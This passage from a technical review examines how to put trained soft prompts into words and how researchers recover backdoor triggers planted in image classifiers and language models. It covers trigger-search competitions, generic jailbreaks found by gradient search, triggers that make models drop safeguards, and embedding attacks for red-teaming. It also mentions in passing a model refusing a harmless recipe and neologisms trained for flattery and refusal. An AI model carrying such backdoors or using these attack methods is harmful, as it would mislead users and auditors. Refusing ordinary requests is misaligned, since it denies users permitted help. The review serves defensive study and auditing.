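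Several things may explain why this reading kept even a quarter and did better than others. The prompts had only one to three vectors, which started at the embedding of a space character and stayed near it, so replacing them changed the input less than replacing the conciseness vectors with "London" and the other nearest words would. The model also still had the image and the names of the objects to find, so the soft prompt only had to adjust a task that the rest of the input already specified, whereas in the arithmetic experiment it had to supply the task itself.

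It's also possible that the particular tokens didn't matter. According to the paper, the token closest to a trained vector is usually a space, which is also the token the vector started from. Replacing the vector with a space should therefore roughly restore the model's original behavior, yet scores moved by up to 3.4 points in one direction and 2.5 in the other. Either some of the nearest tokens were not plain spaces, or adding a space between the image and the question is enough to change the answers. Testing the model with untrained spaces in the same positions would settle this.

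In either case, the result does not show that the reading describes the prompt. Even if a blank keeps a third of the benefit, a person who sees it learns nothing about how the prompt helps the model find lacrosse players. Passing a plug-in test is therefore not enough to show that a reading is a description.

Text tokens may also be the wrong place to look for the nearest neighbors of such a model's soft prompts. When the researchers removed the object's name from the question, so that the soft prompt had to stand in for it, the image patches nearest to the trained vectors showed the object, while the nearest text tokens stayed close to the starting point. In the substitution test, image patches left the model unable to produce any valid detections on three datasets. But that test used prompts trained with the names present, and the patches nearest to those prompts had not matched the objects.

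## Having the model put a soft prompt into words

The nearest word to a trained vector leaves out everything the model does with that vector after the embedding layer. Newer methods use the model's own processing to produce a description, which can be a whole sentence. A fluent sentence can still be wrong, so it needs a plug-in test, which gives a score of the form

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{x_{\text{description}} - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}}.$$

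Here $x$ is any score for the behavior. The base is the model's score with no special prompt, and the target is the score of the soft prompt or of the data it learned from. A share of 1 means the description moves the score all the way from the base to the target, and 0 means it has no effect on the score.

### Patching a soft prompt into a list of descriptions

InSPEcT, the method that Ramati and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the model twice. In the first run, the model processes the soft prompt, and the researcher stores the activations of the prompt's vectors at one layer. The second run uses ordinary text that lists short descriptions of other classification tasks with their class labels, followed by one placeholder token for each vector. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the placeholders' activations with the stored ones and lets the model continue the list. If the model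 processes these activations as a task description, it should write that description out.

Ramati and colleagues tried this on two Llama chat models, with 12 soft prompts per task. From a soft prompt trained to sort news articles, they obtained the correct description "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world". Descriptions were better for longer soft prompts and for more accurate ones. They left one of their five tasks out of the results because both the soft prompts and the descriptions were poor.

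Some of the correct descriptions may be lucky guesses. Sentiment classification is so common that a model might write "positive or negative" even for a prompt it can't interpret. When *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* applied InSPEcT to a soft prompt for telling musical instruments apart, the output described a task of telling Shakespeare from Marlowe. The four news topics are much harder to guess than sentiment.

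Ramati and colleagues also looked for bias using SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in which some words are known to correlate spuriously with certain answers. They trained ten soft prompts on it and had the model list the features used for each answer. The spuriously correlated words appeared more often than they did with untrained prompts, while common words and random words became slightly rarer. When a list contained a spuriously correlated word, the model tended to overpredict the associated answer, but otherwise there was no bias on average.

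This could help people debug soft prompts, but the comparison mixes prompts from different stages of training, and the words and the bias may both increase as training goes on. Ramati and colleagues acknowledge that they did no causal test. They also warn that their descriptions can't necessarily replace the soft prompt, so a plug-in test is stricter than the standard they set themselves.

### Training a translator

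*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, from May 2026, trains a copy of Llama 3.1 8B as a translator that puts soft prompts into words. The researchers trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each of 539 language tasks and paired it with the task's written instructions, which they also paraphrased ten times. The translator learned to produce the instructions from the vectors. A second translator, trained on 5,500 small classification datasets, only had to list the five labels in each dataset. It found 80% of the labels on new datasets.

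For the plug-in test, the researchers used the first translator on 96 new tasks and scored the word overlap between the model's outputs and the correct ones. The soft prompts averaged 0.70. The translator's descriptions averaged 0.22, about 32% of that, and InSPEcT's averaged 0.09, or 13%. These ratios don't subtract the model's score with an uninformative prompt, which was apparently a little below 0.09. By the formula above, the translator therefore kept between 21% and 31% of the soft prompts' benefit.

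This understates how good the descriptions are. In a check on the training tasks, the official instructions scored only about 0.24, so even a perfect description would have kept little more. Each soft prompt was trained on 450 examples, so it probably encodes the usual length and wording of the answers as well as the task. An overlap score heavily rewards matching that length and wording. A low share can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that no short instruction works as well as training.

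However, the 0.22 comes from the best of ten descriptions, chosen by how well each worked on the task's training examples. Without that selection, the translator scored 0.18. Someone given an unknown soft prompt may have no examples for choosing among descriptions.

Individual descriptions ranged from nearly exact to completely wrong. For a task about whether one event could cause another, the translator described judging explanations for plot holes, though it got the labels "plausible" and "not plausible" right. For film reviews on a five-point scale, it described sorting messages into invitations, retweets and information. The translator learned from task instructions, so it can describe what a soft prompt is for but not how the prompt works. It therefore wouldn't reveal a bias like those in SNLI.

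The second translator also succeeded with soft prompts that worked badly. One prompt for sorting sentences into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was only 41% accurate, yet the translator listed all five labels. The researchers suggest that the vectors contain the right instructions but the model fails to carry them out. The translator, which has different weights, may instead have learned to detect traces that the original model doesn't use. Its description would then be true of the vectors but not of how the model uses them.

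A description could pass a plug-in test even if the soft prompt contributed nothing to it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* had its vision-language model describe the objects in each training image with the trained vectors in place, then condensed the answers into one instruction. This instruction matched the best prompt-search method, which scored 12.5 on the detection benchmark. Handwritten instructions scored 11.3, and soft prompts scored 14.7 when placed at the better of two positions for each dataset. But the model could see the images while it wrote, so it might have produced a good instruction without the trained vectors. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure without the soft prompt and credited the soft prompt only with the difference between the two results. Any plug-in test needs this control if the model can see the task's data while it writes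 the description.

### Teaching the model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding. Every training question ended with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and training made the desired kind of answer more likely than the model's usual kind. The new word is in effect a one-vector soft prompt used as an adjective. Because the rest of the model doesn't change, anyone can then ask the model what the word means.

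The researchers trained words for seven behaviors, with 2,100 examples each, and asked for two kinds of description. The first was a list of synonyms. The second was a single instruction. To get it, they asked Gemma twelve questions, such as what instruction would cause its behavior, and had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the answers. They then introduced the plug-in test to check the results. The table shows what share of the gap between Gemma's normal behavior and the training data each version closed.

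| Behavior | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

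The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, but the content of Gemma's answers may not be the only reason. The answers often displayed the behavior too. For example, the answers about the "like" word were full of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up on this, which would make a long description partly Gemini's account of how Gemma writes.

The 127% for wrong answers exposes a weakness in the test. The new word was trained on answers that another model had written to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, but the description calls for a random word or a random string of characters. The description scores well because gibberish counts as a wrong answer, but a reader would expect the new word to produce gibberish. A plug-in test with a single score can't detect this mismatch, though comparing the answers on other measures, such as length and fluency,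 might.

The synonyms did much worse. "Statement", for single-sentence answers, accounts for about half of the total, and the other six first synonyms averaged 15%. Many synonyms also seem to come from the word whose embedding the vector started at. The vector for frequent use of "like" started at "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The vector for short answers started at "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Repeating the training from several unrelated words and keeping only the synonyms that recur would help separate what the vector learned from the influence of its starting word.

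*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method with two words on Mistral 7B. Both vectors started at "general", and the synonyms made more sense: "brief" and "succinct" for answers under 50 words, and "childlike" and "simple" for answers suited to schoolchildren. When asked to describe the second word, the model sometimes produced made-up words, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were failed attempts at the new word, which the model had hardly been trained to produce.

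They also compared the new words with the plain instructions that had generated the training data. For short answers, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the new word closed 95.5%. For children's answers, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% against the new word's 69.2%. A trained word therefore doesn't necessarily capture more of a behavior than a good English phrase does.

### The case of "lack"

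Hewitt and colleagues got a stranger synonym in an early experiment, in which they trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The list included "no", "absence" and "lack". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, the researchers first took "lack" for a failure. But when they added "Give me a lack answer" after each question, Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training data averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed about 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training data. It also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

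Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms", meaning descriptions that change a model's behavior in the right way even though people see no connection. According to the blog post, "lack" is a better description than "single-sentence". When asked for a "lack" answer about tiramisu, Gemma replied "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The trained word produced the same clipped tone, which an explicit request for a single sentence did not.

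Before listing the synonyms, however, Gemma's response incorrectly described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". The synonyms fit that invented meaning, so "lack" may have come from a vague association with absence rather than from knowledge of what the word does.

Some other nouns in the same slot also shortened the answers. "Text" brought them down to 17.7 sentences, almost as far as "lack", while "record" had no effect. An odd noun before "answer" may often make Gemma reply briefly. Gemma had suggested all of these nouns itself, so the obvious control is to try nouns it didn't suggest. If many of them work as well as "lack", the effect of "lack" is better evidence about the phrase "Give me a ___ answer" than about the trained vector.

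If "lack" passes this control, that would support the claim that the association exists in both Gemma and Gemini. This would suggest that it isn't peculiar to Gemma, though Google trained both models and may have used similar data. The word would still fail as a description, because nobody who read it would predict single-sentence answers. People could learn what it does only by observing its effect on a model, as with the vector it was supposed to explain. The plug-in test measures whether a description works on a model, so testing whether it helps people predict the model's behavior requires showing it to them and asking what the model will do.

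The word "lack" is still more useful than the vector in some ways, because anyone can type it, try it on other models and look for ordinary sentences in which it has the same effect. It is a good starting point for an investigation, but the explanation would have to come from that investigation.

### Putting the soft prompt inside a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* suggests that a model can describe new words because they are trained inside sentences, and tests the idea on ordinary soft prompts. The conciseness prompt that reads as "London" came before the user's message and had no grammatical role. It reproduced 97% of the real instruction's effect on the model's output probabilities, but when asked to explain it, Gemma 3 4B gave muddled answers such as "Rewrite." A second soft prompt, which made Gemma respond in Spanish, affected the explanations too, and all of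 them were in Spanish.

The alternative is to train the four vectors inside a frame, such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." or "You should ___." Drawing a frame at random at each step keeps the vectors from depending on one sentence. The framed conciseness prompt reproduced 99% of the effect, and Gemma correctly described it as "Be concise." It described the framed Spanish prompt, in English, as "Please respond in Spanish."

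Plugging these descriptions back in would reveal little, because the soft prompts were trained to imitate those very instructions. For a third target, which had no instruction behind it, the researcher added a steering vector to Gemma's activations that moved it from helpful assistant to brooding literary narrator, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The framed version reproduced 66% of the effect and the unframed one 76%. Gemma's descriptions of the framed prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and, with a name it made up, "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos." A plug-in test would be informative here, but the article doesn't report one.

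The article extends its comparison of SAE features to the framed prompts and the other two targets. The table shows how many of the features activated by the real instruction or steering vector are also active for each soft prompt.

| Target | Features active for the target | Shared without a frame | Shared with a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 532 | 5 | 36 (7%) |
| Respond in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 (13%) |
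| Literary narrator | 3,579 | 21 | 73 (2%) |

Framing clearly helped. The 36 shared features include detectors for conciseness and brevity, and the SAE could reconstruct the framed prompt's activations about as well as those of random tokens, whereas its error on the unframed prompt was roughly 50 times as large. But 93% of the written instruction's features are missing from the framed prompt, so the article's claim that the two break down into "the same features" is far too strong. The two inputs lead to nearly the same outputs and get the same description, but the model processes them mostly differently in this layer. An exact description is therefore not evidence that the model processes the soft prompt the way it processes the written instruction.

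The counts are also hard to interpret without a control. Framing reliably activated one feature that detects the position of a command verb, but the frame supplies that position whatever the vectors mean. Random vectors in the same frames would show how many of the 36 features come from the frame alone. For the literary narrator, the unframed prompt shared all 21 of its features with the steering vector, although those features only detect noise and anomalies. Some overlap is almost inevitable with 3,579 features active.

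A frame may influence the description, just as a constraint influences an optimized image. "Be ___." and "Act ___." make a character's name a likely answer, which may be why Gemma described the narrator prompt as a named character. The article treats that description as a discovery about the steering vector. Training with a frame such as "Write in a ___ style." would show whether the characters persist.

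All this evidence comes from one small model and three targets. The method also has to be part of training, so it can't be used on a soft prompt that is already trained.

### Letting the plug-in test choose the description

Methods other than a sentence frame can also produce accurate descriptions. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) wanted to recover a model's instruction to love a certain animal using only number sequences the model had written. Training another model on such numbers can pass on the preference, although the numbers appear meaningless.

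Their method, SALVE, trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors that makes the numbers more probable. The vectors replace the system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before the conversation starts. SALVE then asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often gives a generic answer, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. In each round, it generates up to 64 candidates, substitutes each for the soft prompt, and keeps the four that make the numbers most probable.

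Hu and colleagues ran SALVE and several other methods five times for each of four animals on Qwen2.5-7B. LARGO, an earlier method, also has the model describe a soft prompt, while GBDA and GCG search for tokens directly. A lower loss means the numbers are more probable.

| Prompt | Loss on the numbers | How often the model names the animal as its favorite | Recovered prompts that mention the animal |
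|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 98% | n/a |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 80% | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | 4% | n/a |

GBDA's unreadable strings keep 63% of the original instruction's effect as measured by loss, compared with 76% for SALVE. They keep only about 5% of its effect on the stated preference, while SALVE keeps 89%. The strings made the numbers more probable without conveying the love of cats or owls. A description can therefore get a good plug-in score on the data used for the search without capturing the behavior people care about. A second measure on different questions is a much better check.

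Generating many descriptions and keeping the best also found the animal in 18 of 20 runs, so the step-by-step search added little here. Most of the success came from having the model describe the soft prompt.

### When people have no word for it

Every method so far rests on the assumption that a good description exists in human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt this. They assume that people and models divide up the world differently, so a model may have concepts that no human word fits. Their best example is AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person. Another team found concepts in it that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters.

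Familiar labels can also hide differences between a model's concept and the human one. Researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model that tracked how positive a text was. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the model's category to differ from the human one in systematic ways, and think the name discourages people from looking for those differences. If they are right, translating a trained vector into English can lose what makes it interesting, and the vector itself is more faithful than the translation. People should then treat the vector as a new word and learn its meaning by using it.

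The position paper gives a small demonstration. The researchers had Gemma rate its own answers, then trained a new word to favor the highest-rated answers over the lowest. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. People can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, even without a definition of the word. The effect was modest, with "extremely" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 in Gemma's ratings and "extremely not" answers averaging 3.2.

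The later experiments by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also offer some support. They trained one word to stand for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, a quality that people would struggle to recognize. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time with five examples instead. But the seven behaviors in the plug-in table all came from English instructions, such as "Be as verbose as possible," so the 17% that the long descriptions failed to capture on average can't show that English lacks words for them.

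People can't check a vector they can't read, and calling the vector faithful doesn't help, because the vector is what needs explaining. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* treats unreadable soft prompts as a safety problem because nobody can verify that a prompt does only what its supplier claims without knowing what it encodes. Testing the prompt shows only the behavior that the chosen inputs trigger. A description lets people anticipate untested cases, such as how the applicant-ranking prompt imagined by Khashabi and colleagues would treat minority applicants.

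The position paper concedes that a long description may be possible for any concept, and that new words don't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Its remaining argument is that new words are convenient. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would communicate badly, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". Convenience is a good reason to use trained words for controlling a model, but not a reason for an auditor to accept one without a description.

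If a description keeps 83% of a vector's effect, the rest could be harmless differences in style or something the supplier wanted to hide, and the score doesn't show which. An auditor can check directly by running the vector and its description on the same questions and reading the pairs of answers that differ most.

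## Recovering triggers that were planted on purpose

Planted triggers give researchers a known correct answer, which an auditor lacks when comparing a trained vector with its description. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behavior that someone trains a model to show only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a small picture. The researcher who planted the trigger can ask other people to find it, then mark the optimized input they produce as a right or wrong explanation of the behavior. This isn't possible with an ordinary unit, because nobody knows for certain what the unit responds to.

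### Rebuilding a trigger in an image

The best-known early method for images is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. It assumes that the trigger is a small patch that makes the network assign any image to a target class $t$. For each class, gradient descent adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets where the pattern covers the image:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x \ell\big(t,\; f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

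Here $\ell$ is the classification error, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the last term penalizes large patches. A class that needs an unusually small patch is suspect, and the patch serves as a reconstruction of the trigger.

The penalty reflects a guess that attackers use small, consistent triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US research program, describes methods based on this guess as quite effective in certain scenarios, and more than half of the program's datasets fit those scenarios. The methods can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

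### Asking people to name the trigger

A reconstructed patch can show that a network was tampered with even if people can't tell from it what the trigger was. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers of three types in an ImageNet classifier and tested whether people could identify them.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
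|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar fur makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The comparison covered nine methods of synthesizing pictures. Four were feature visualizations of either the target class's output unit or inner units that feed it, made with either the Fourier method or a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position. The fifth, TABOR, adds further penalties to Neural Cleanse. The other four search for a patch that causes the wrong answer, and one of them, SNAFUE, then looks for natural pictures that the network represents similarly to the patch.

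For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly only 49% of the time. TABOR and the Fourier visualizations showed no convincing success, while the CPPN visualization of the output unit was among the best. The Fourier and CPPN visualizations of that unit came from the same network, so the Fourier version failed because of how it represented the image. People scored highest when they saw the pictures from all nine methods, though the margin was not statistically significant.

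No method helped people find the style triggers, although these worked about as reliably as the patches. People could sometimes identify the natural-object triggers, which were much weaker. So the strength of an input's effect on a network is a poor predictor of whether an optimized picture will help people identify that input.

These scores still compare well with the results of attribution methods, a common approach that highlights the pixels responsible for an answer. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 of these methods, and few clearly outperformed a simple edge detector, even when the image contained the trigger. The benchmark may also be easier than real debugging, because networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly.

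### A follow-up without multiple choice

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which one entry beat the 49% record. Entrants also had the harder task of naming four secret triggers, all natural objects, without eight options to pick from. They could use any method.

| Planted trigger | Class it produced | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
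|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
| Carrot | Drum | Barrel | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Carrot |
| Chair | Coho salmon | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |

A wrong answer could still describe the network accurately. Photographs of punching bags often contain boxing gloves, so the network may well associate gloves with that class without any tampering. "Boxing gloves" could therefore be true of the network without being the planted trigger. The same problem arose with Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualization. When its developers maximized only the class score, the strong natural features of the class tended to hide the trigger, so they changed the objective.

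The two entries that named all four triggers, TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, both compared the tampered network with a clean one. This let them discard whatever any ImageNet network associates with the class. TextCAVs measures how sensitive each network is to a list of written concepts, without synthesizing images. A clean copy helps a lot, but an auditor looking for an accidental fault won't have one.

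### Strings that work but don't match

The same gap is much wider in language models. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, gave entrants a Pythia model with 1,000 planted triggers. Most of what follows comes from *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) and *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a report by the winners of one track.

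Each of 100 target texts, such as a harmful computer command, had ten triggers. One trigger was a harmless sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap. Entrants received all the targets, the triggers for 20 of them and the model from before the tampering. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets.

The competition used two separate scores. REASR measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when given an entrant's string. Recall measured how similar each planted trigger was to the closest string submitted for the same target, averaged over all the triggers. Similarity was measured with BLEU, which reflects how many short word sequences two texts share. Maloyan and colleagues compared several token searches on the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

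| Method | Output matches the target (REASR) | String matches a planted trigger (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences like the known triggers | not reported | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team found strings that made the model produce almost any target, but these strings resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Random sentences score above zero on resemblance because they share some word sequences with the triggers by chance. Straznickas and colleagues give slightly different figures, with 97% and 98% for their own two entries on producing targets and 14 to 16% for random inputs on resemblance to the triggers. They agree that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

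The two GCG rows also show that the results depend heavily on the quality of the search. By tuning GCG's settings, Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. They also report a large gain from a better objective. Someone using only the public version might have concluded that the targets were hard to produce.

### Why a better search doesn't help

Straznickas and colleagues tested whether each planted trigger was the most effective string for its target by starting GCG at the trigger. In the smaller model, the search stayed at only about 33% of the triggers. From the rest, it moved to strings that made the target even more probable. In an earlier version of the model, before the organizers had made the triggers harder to find, it stayed at only 5.5%. A perfect search for the most effective string would therefore usually return something other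 than the trigger.

Several teams tried objectives designed to favor the planted triggers, but none succeeded. However, a search for one target's trigger ran much faster when it started from the known trigger of an unrelated target, sometimes needing only one to three steps. Planting the triggers had evidently left some structure that connects them, but nobody worked out what it was.

A string that works is evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that

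$$\frac{P(\text{search finds a working string} \mid \text{backdoor})}{P(\text{search finds a working string} \mid \text{no backdoor})}$$

exceeds 1. If a search succeeds on nearly every model, finding a string reveals almost nothing about whether anyone tampered with this one.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behavior to look for but has no clean copy of the model. Gradient-based prompt searches never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found generic jailbreaks, strings that break a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. At least one search was bound to favor these because its objective rewarded a stock phrase of agreement.

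A much simpler method did better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the behavior. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. Including the trigger in the list is fair when it is a single token, because a defender could try the whole vocabulary. It would matter for longer triggers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about $2 \times 10^{15}$ three-token phrases, too many to try.

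Even ranking first among the candidates can be uninformative. In one model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. In another model, 344 other candidates outranked the trigger. Hughes and colleagues therefore added an internal measurement that estimates how tightly the input and the weights jointly control the behavior. Planted triggers lowered this number sharply and most jailbreaks did not, so filtering by it removed most of the false candidates. The paper uses a cutoff of 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cutoff fixed in advance.

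Optimization can recover triggers in easier settings. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested language models that sort texts into a few classes, and its token search found the planted triggers far more faithfully than older methods. The older methods sometimes found the one-token trigger "mb" but did much worse on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) criticized earlier papers on trigger reconstruction for never showing that they found the true triggers. It also points out that a search must exclude words naturally associated with the target answer, which is the text version of the boxing-gloves problem.

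### Looking where the trigger left traces

The most successful recent methods for language models search a smaller space. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner from Microsoft that relies on models memorizing the training examples that planted the backdoor.

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write freely under 510 different sampling settings.
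2. Collect the fragments that recur in this text.
3. Put each fragment before ordinary questions and score three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual answer.
4. Test whether the ten best fragments really change the model's behavior.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and flagged none of 13 clean models. The recovered strings matched the planted trigger exactly for the Phi-4-mini models and had an average similarity to it of 0.65 for the Llama-3.1-8B models. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six. One of the five recovered strings didn't resemble the planted trigger, but it still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

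The method depends on memorization. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked for memorized examples in its own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models whose training data had biased them on whole tasks, with no trigger. Text from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, but the scanner flagged none of the models. This result was correct about triggers, but an auditor who relied on it would have passed 18 tampered models.

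In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for triggers without running the model. A statistic computed from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Training with a penalty against the statistic could push the trigger out of first place overall, but it still ranked first in some individual part of the weights.

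### What the model learned may not be what was planted

Models often learn a looser trigger than the one planted, although scoring a recovered trigger against the planted one assumes they learned it exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random pieces of a trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and found that a single token set off the smallest model about half the time. A vertical bar alone could be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced the harmful responses.

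Triggers defined by meaning spread in a similar way. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to drop its safeguards when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. The model then also dropped them when a prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases.

An auditor who reports "a vertical bar" or "American politicians" has misidentified what the attacker planted but may have described the model correctly. The same defense doesn't work for the strings from the Trojan Detection Challenge, because a search can also find strings that force outputs from untouched models. Running a recovered string on the original model would help to separate the two cases, because a string that also works there doesn't depend on the tampering.

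When a trigger is defined by meaning, the goal should be to recover that meaning rather than an exact string. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained vectors that produce the hidden behavior when added to a model's activations, then interpreted each vector using the SAE latents it most resembled. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues used natural inputs instead of optimized ones. They fine-tuned a clean model to copy the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then ranked 518 groups of new prompts by how much the two models still differed. In one exercise, the hidden trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The ranking scored 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.18. Such a ranking points an auditor to the right subject, which is less informative than the trigger itself but more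 informative than an unreadable string. However, the researchers used their knowledge of the triggers to include a few groups close to them, reasoning that any large collection would contain such groups.

### Glitch tokens, which nobody planted

Odd inputs have also led to a real discovery when nobody knew in advance what there was to find. In early 2023, as part of their work on generating prompts by optimization, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins grouped the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's center. A center, like a soft-prompt vector, matches no word. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that most clusters made at least some sense, but the same strange tokens kept turning up as the nearest ones. These tokens lay close to the center of the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

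*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), named after one of the tokens, describes how GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behaved bizarrely when given such tokens. One model reliably insulted Watkins, a co-author. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's answers vary at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always get the same answer.

These "glitch tokens" are in the vocabulary but occur so rarely in the training text that training hardly changes their embeddings. Unlike the strings from the Trojan Detection Challenge, they had a cause that people could check independently. Anyone could type a token to see the model fail and, with access to the training text, count how often the token occurred.

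The nearest words were useless as descriptions of the cluster centers, but the same words kept appearing, which exposed a fault in the vocabulary. The rare musical symbol nearest to all 40 arithmetic vectors in the Qwen experiment may be a token of the same kind. Asking the model to repeat it would be an easy first check.

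## What soft prompts and embedding attacks show in red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can fail. A red team often looks for behavior that nobody planted, so it has no trigger to recover and instead tries to find out whether any input could produce the behavior. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that testing inputs gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, since nobody can try every string.

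Optimizing vectors promises a bound from the other side. Every text of $L$ tokens is also a soft prompt of $L$ vectors, namely the embeddings of those tokens. The best soft prompt therefore does at least as well as the best text of the same length:

$$\min_{S \in \mathbb{R}^{L \times d}} \ell(S) \;\le\; \min_{t \in V^L} \ell(E(t)),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the target behavior and $V$ the vocabulary. If even the best vectors fail, no text of that length can succeed.

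The search also takes much less computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) needed 20 passes through the model to find one set of altered embeddings, while an earlier project that used the token search GCG needed 2,570 passes to find one string.

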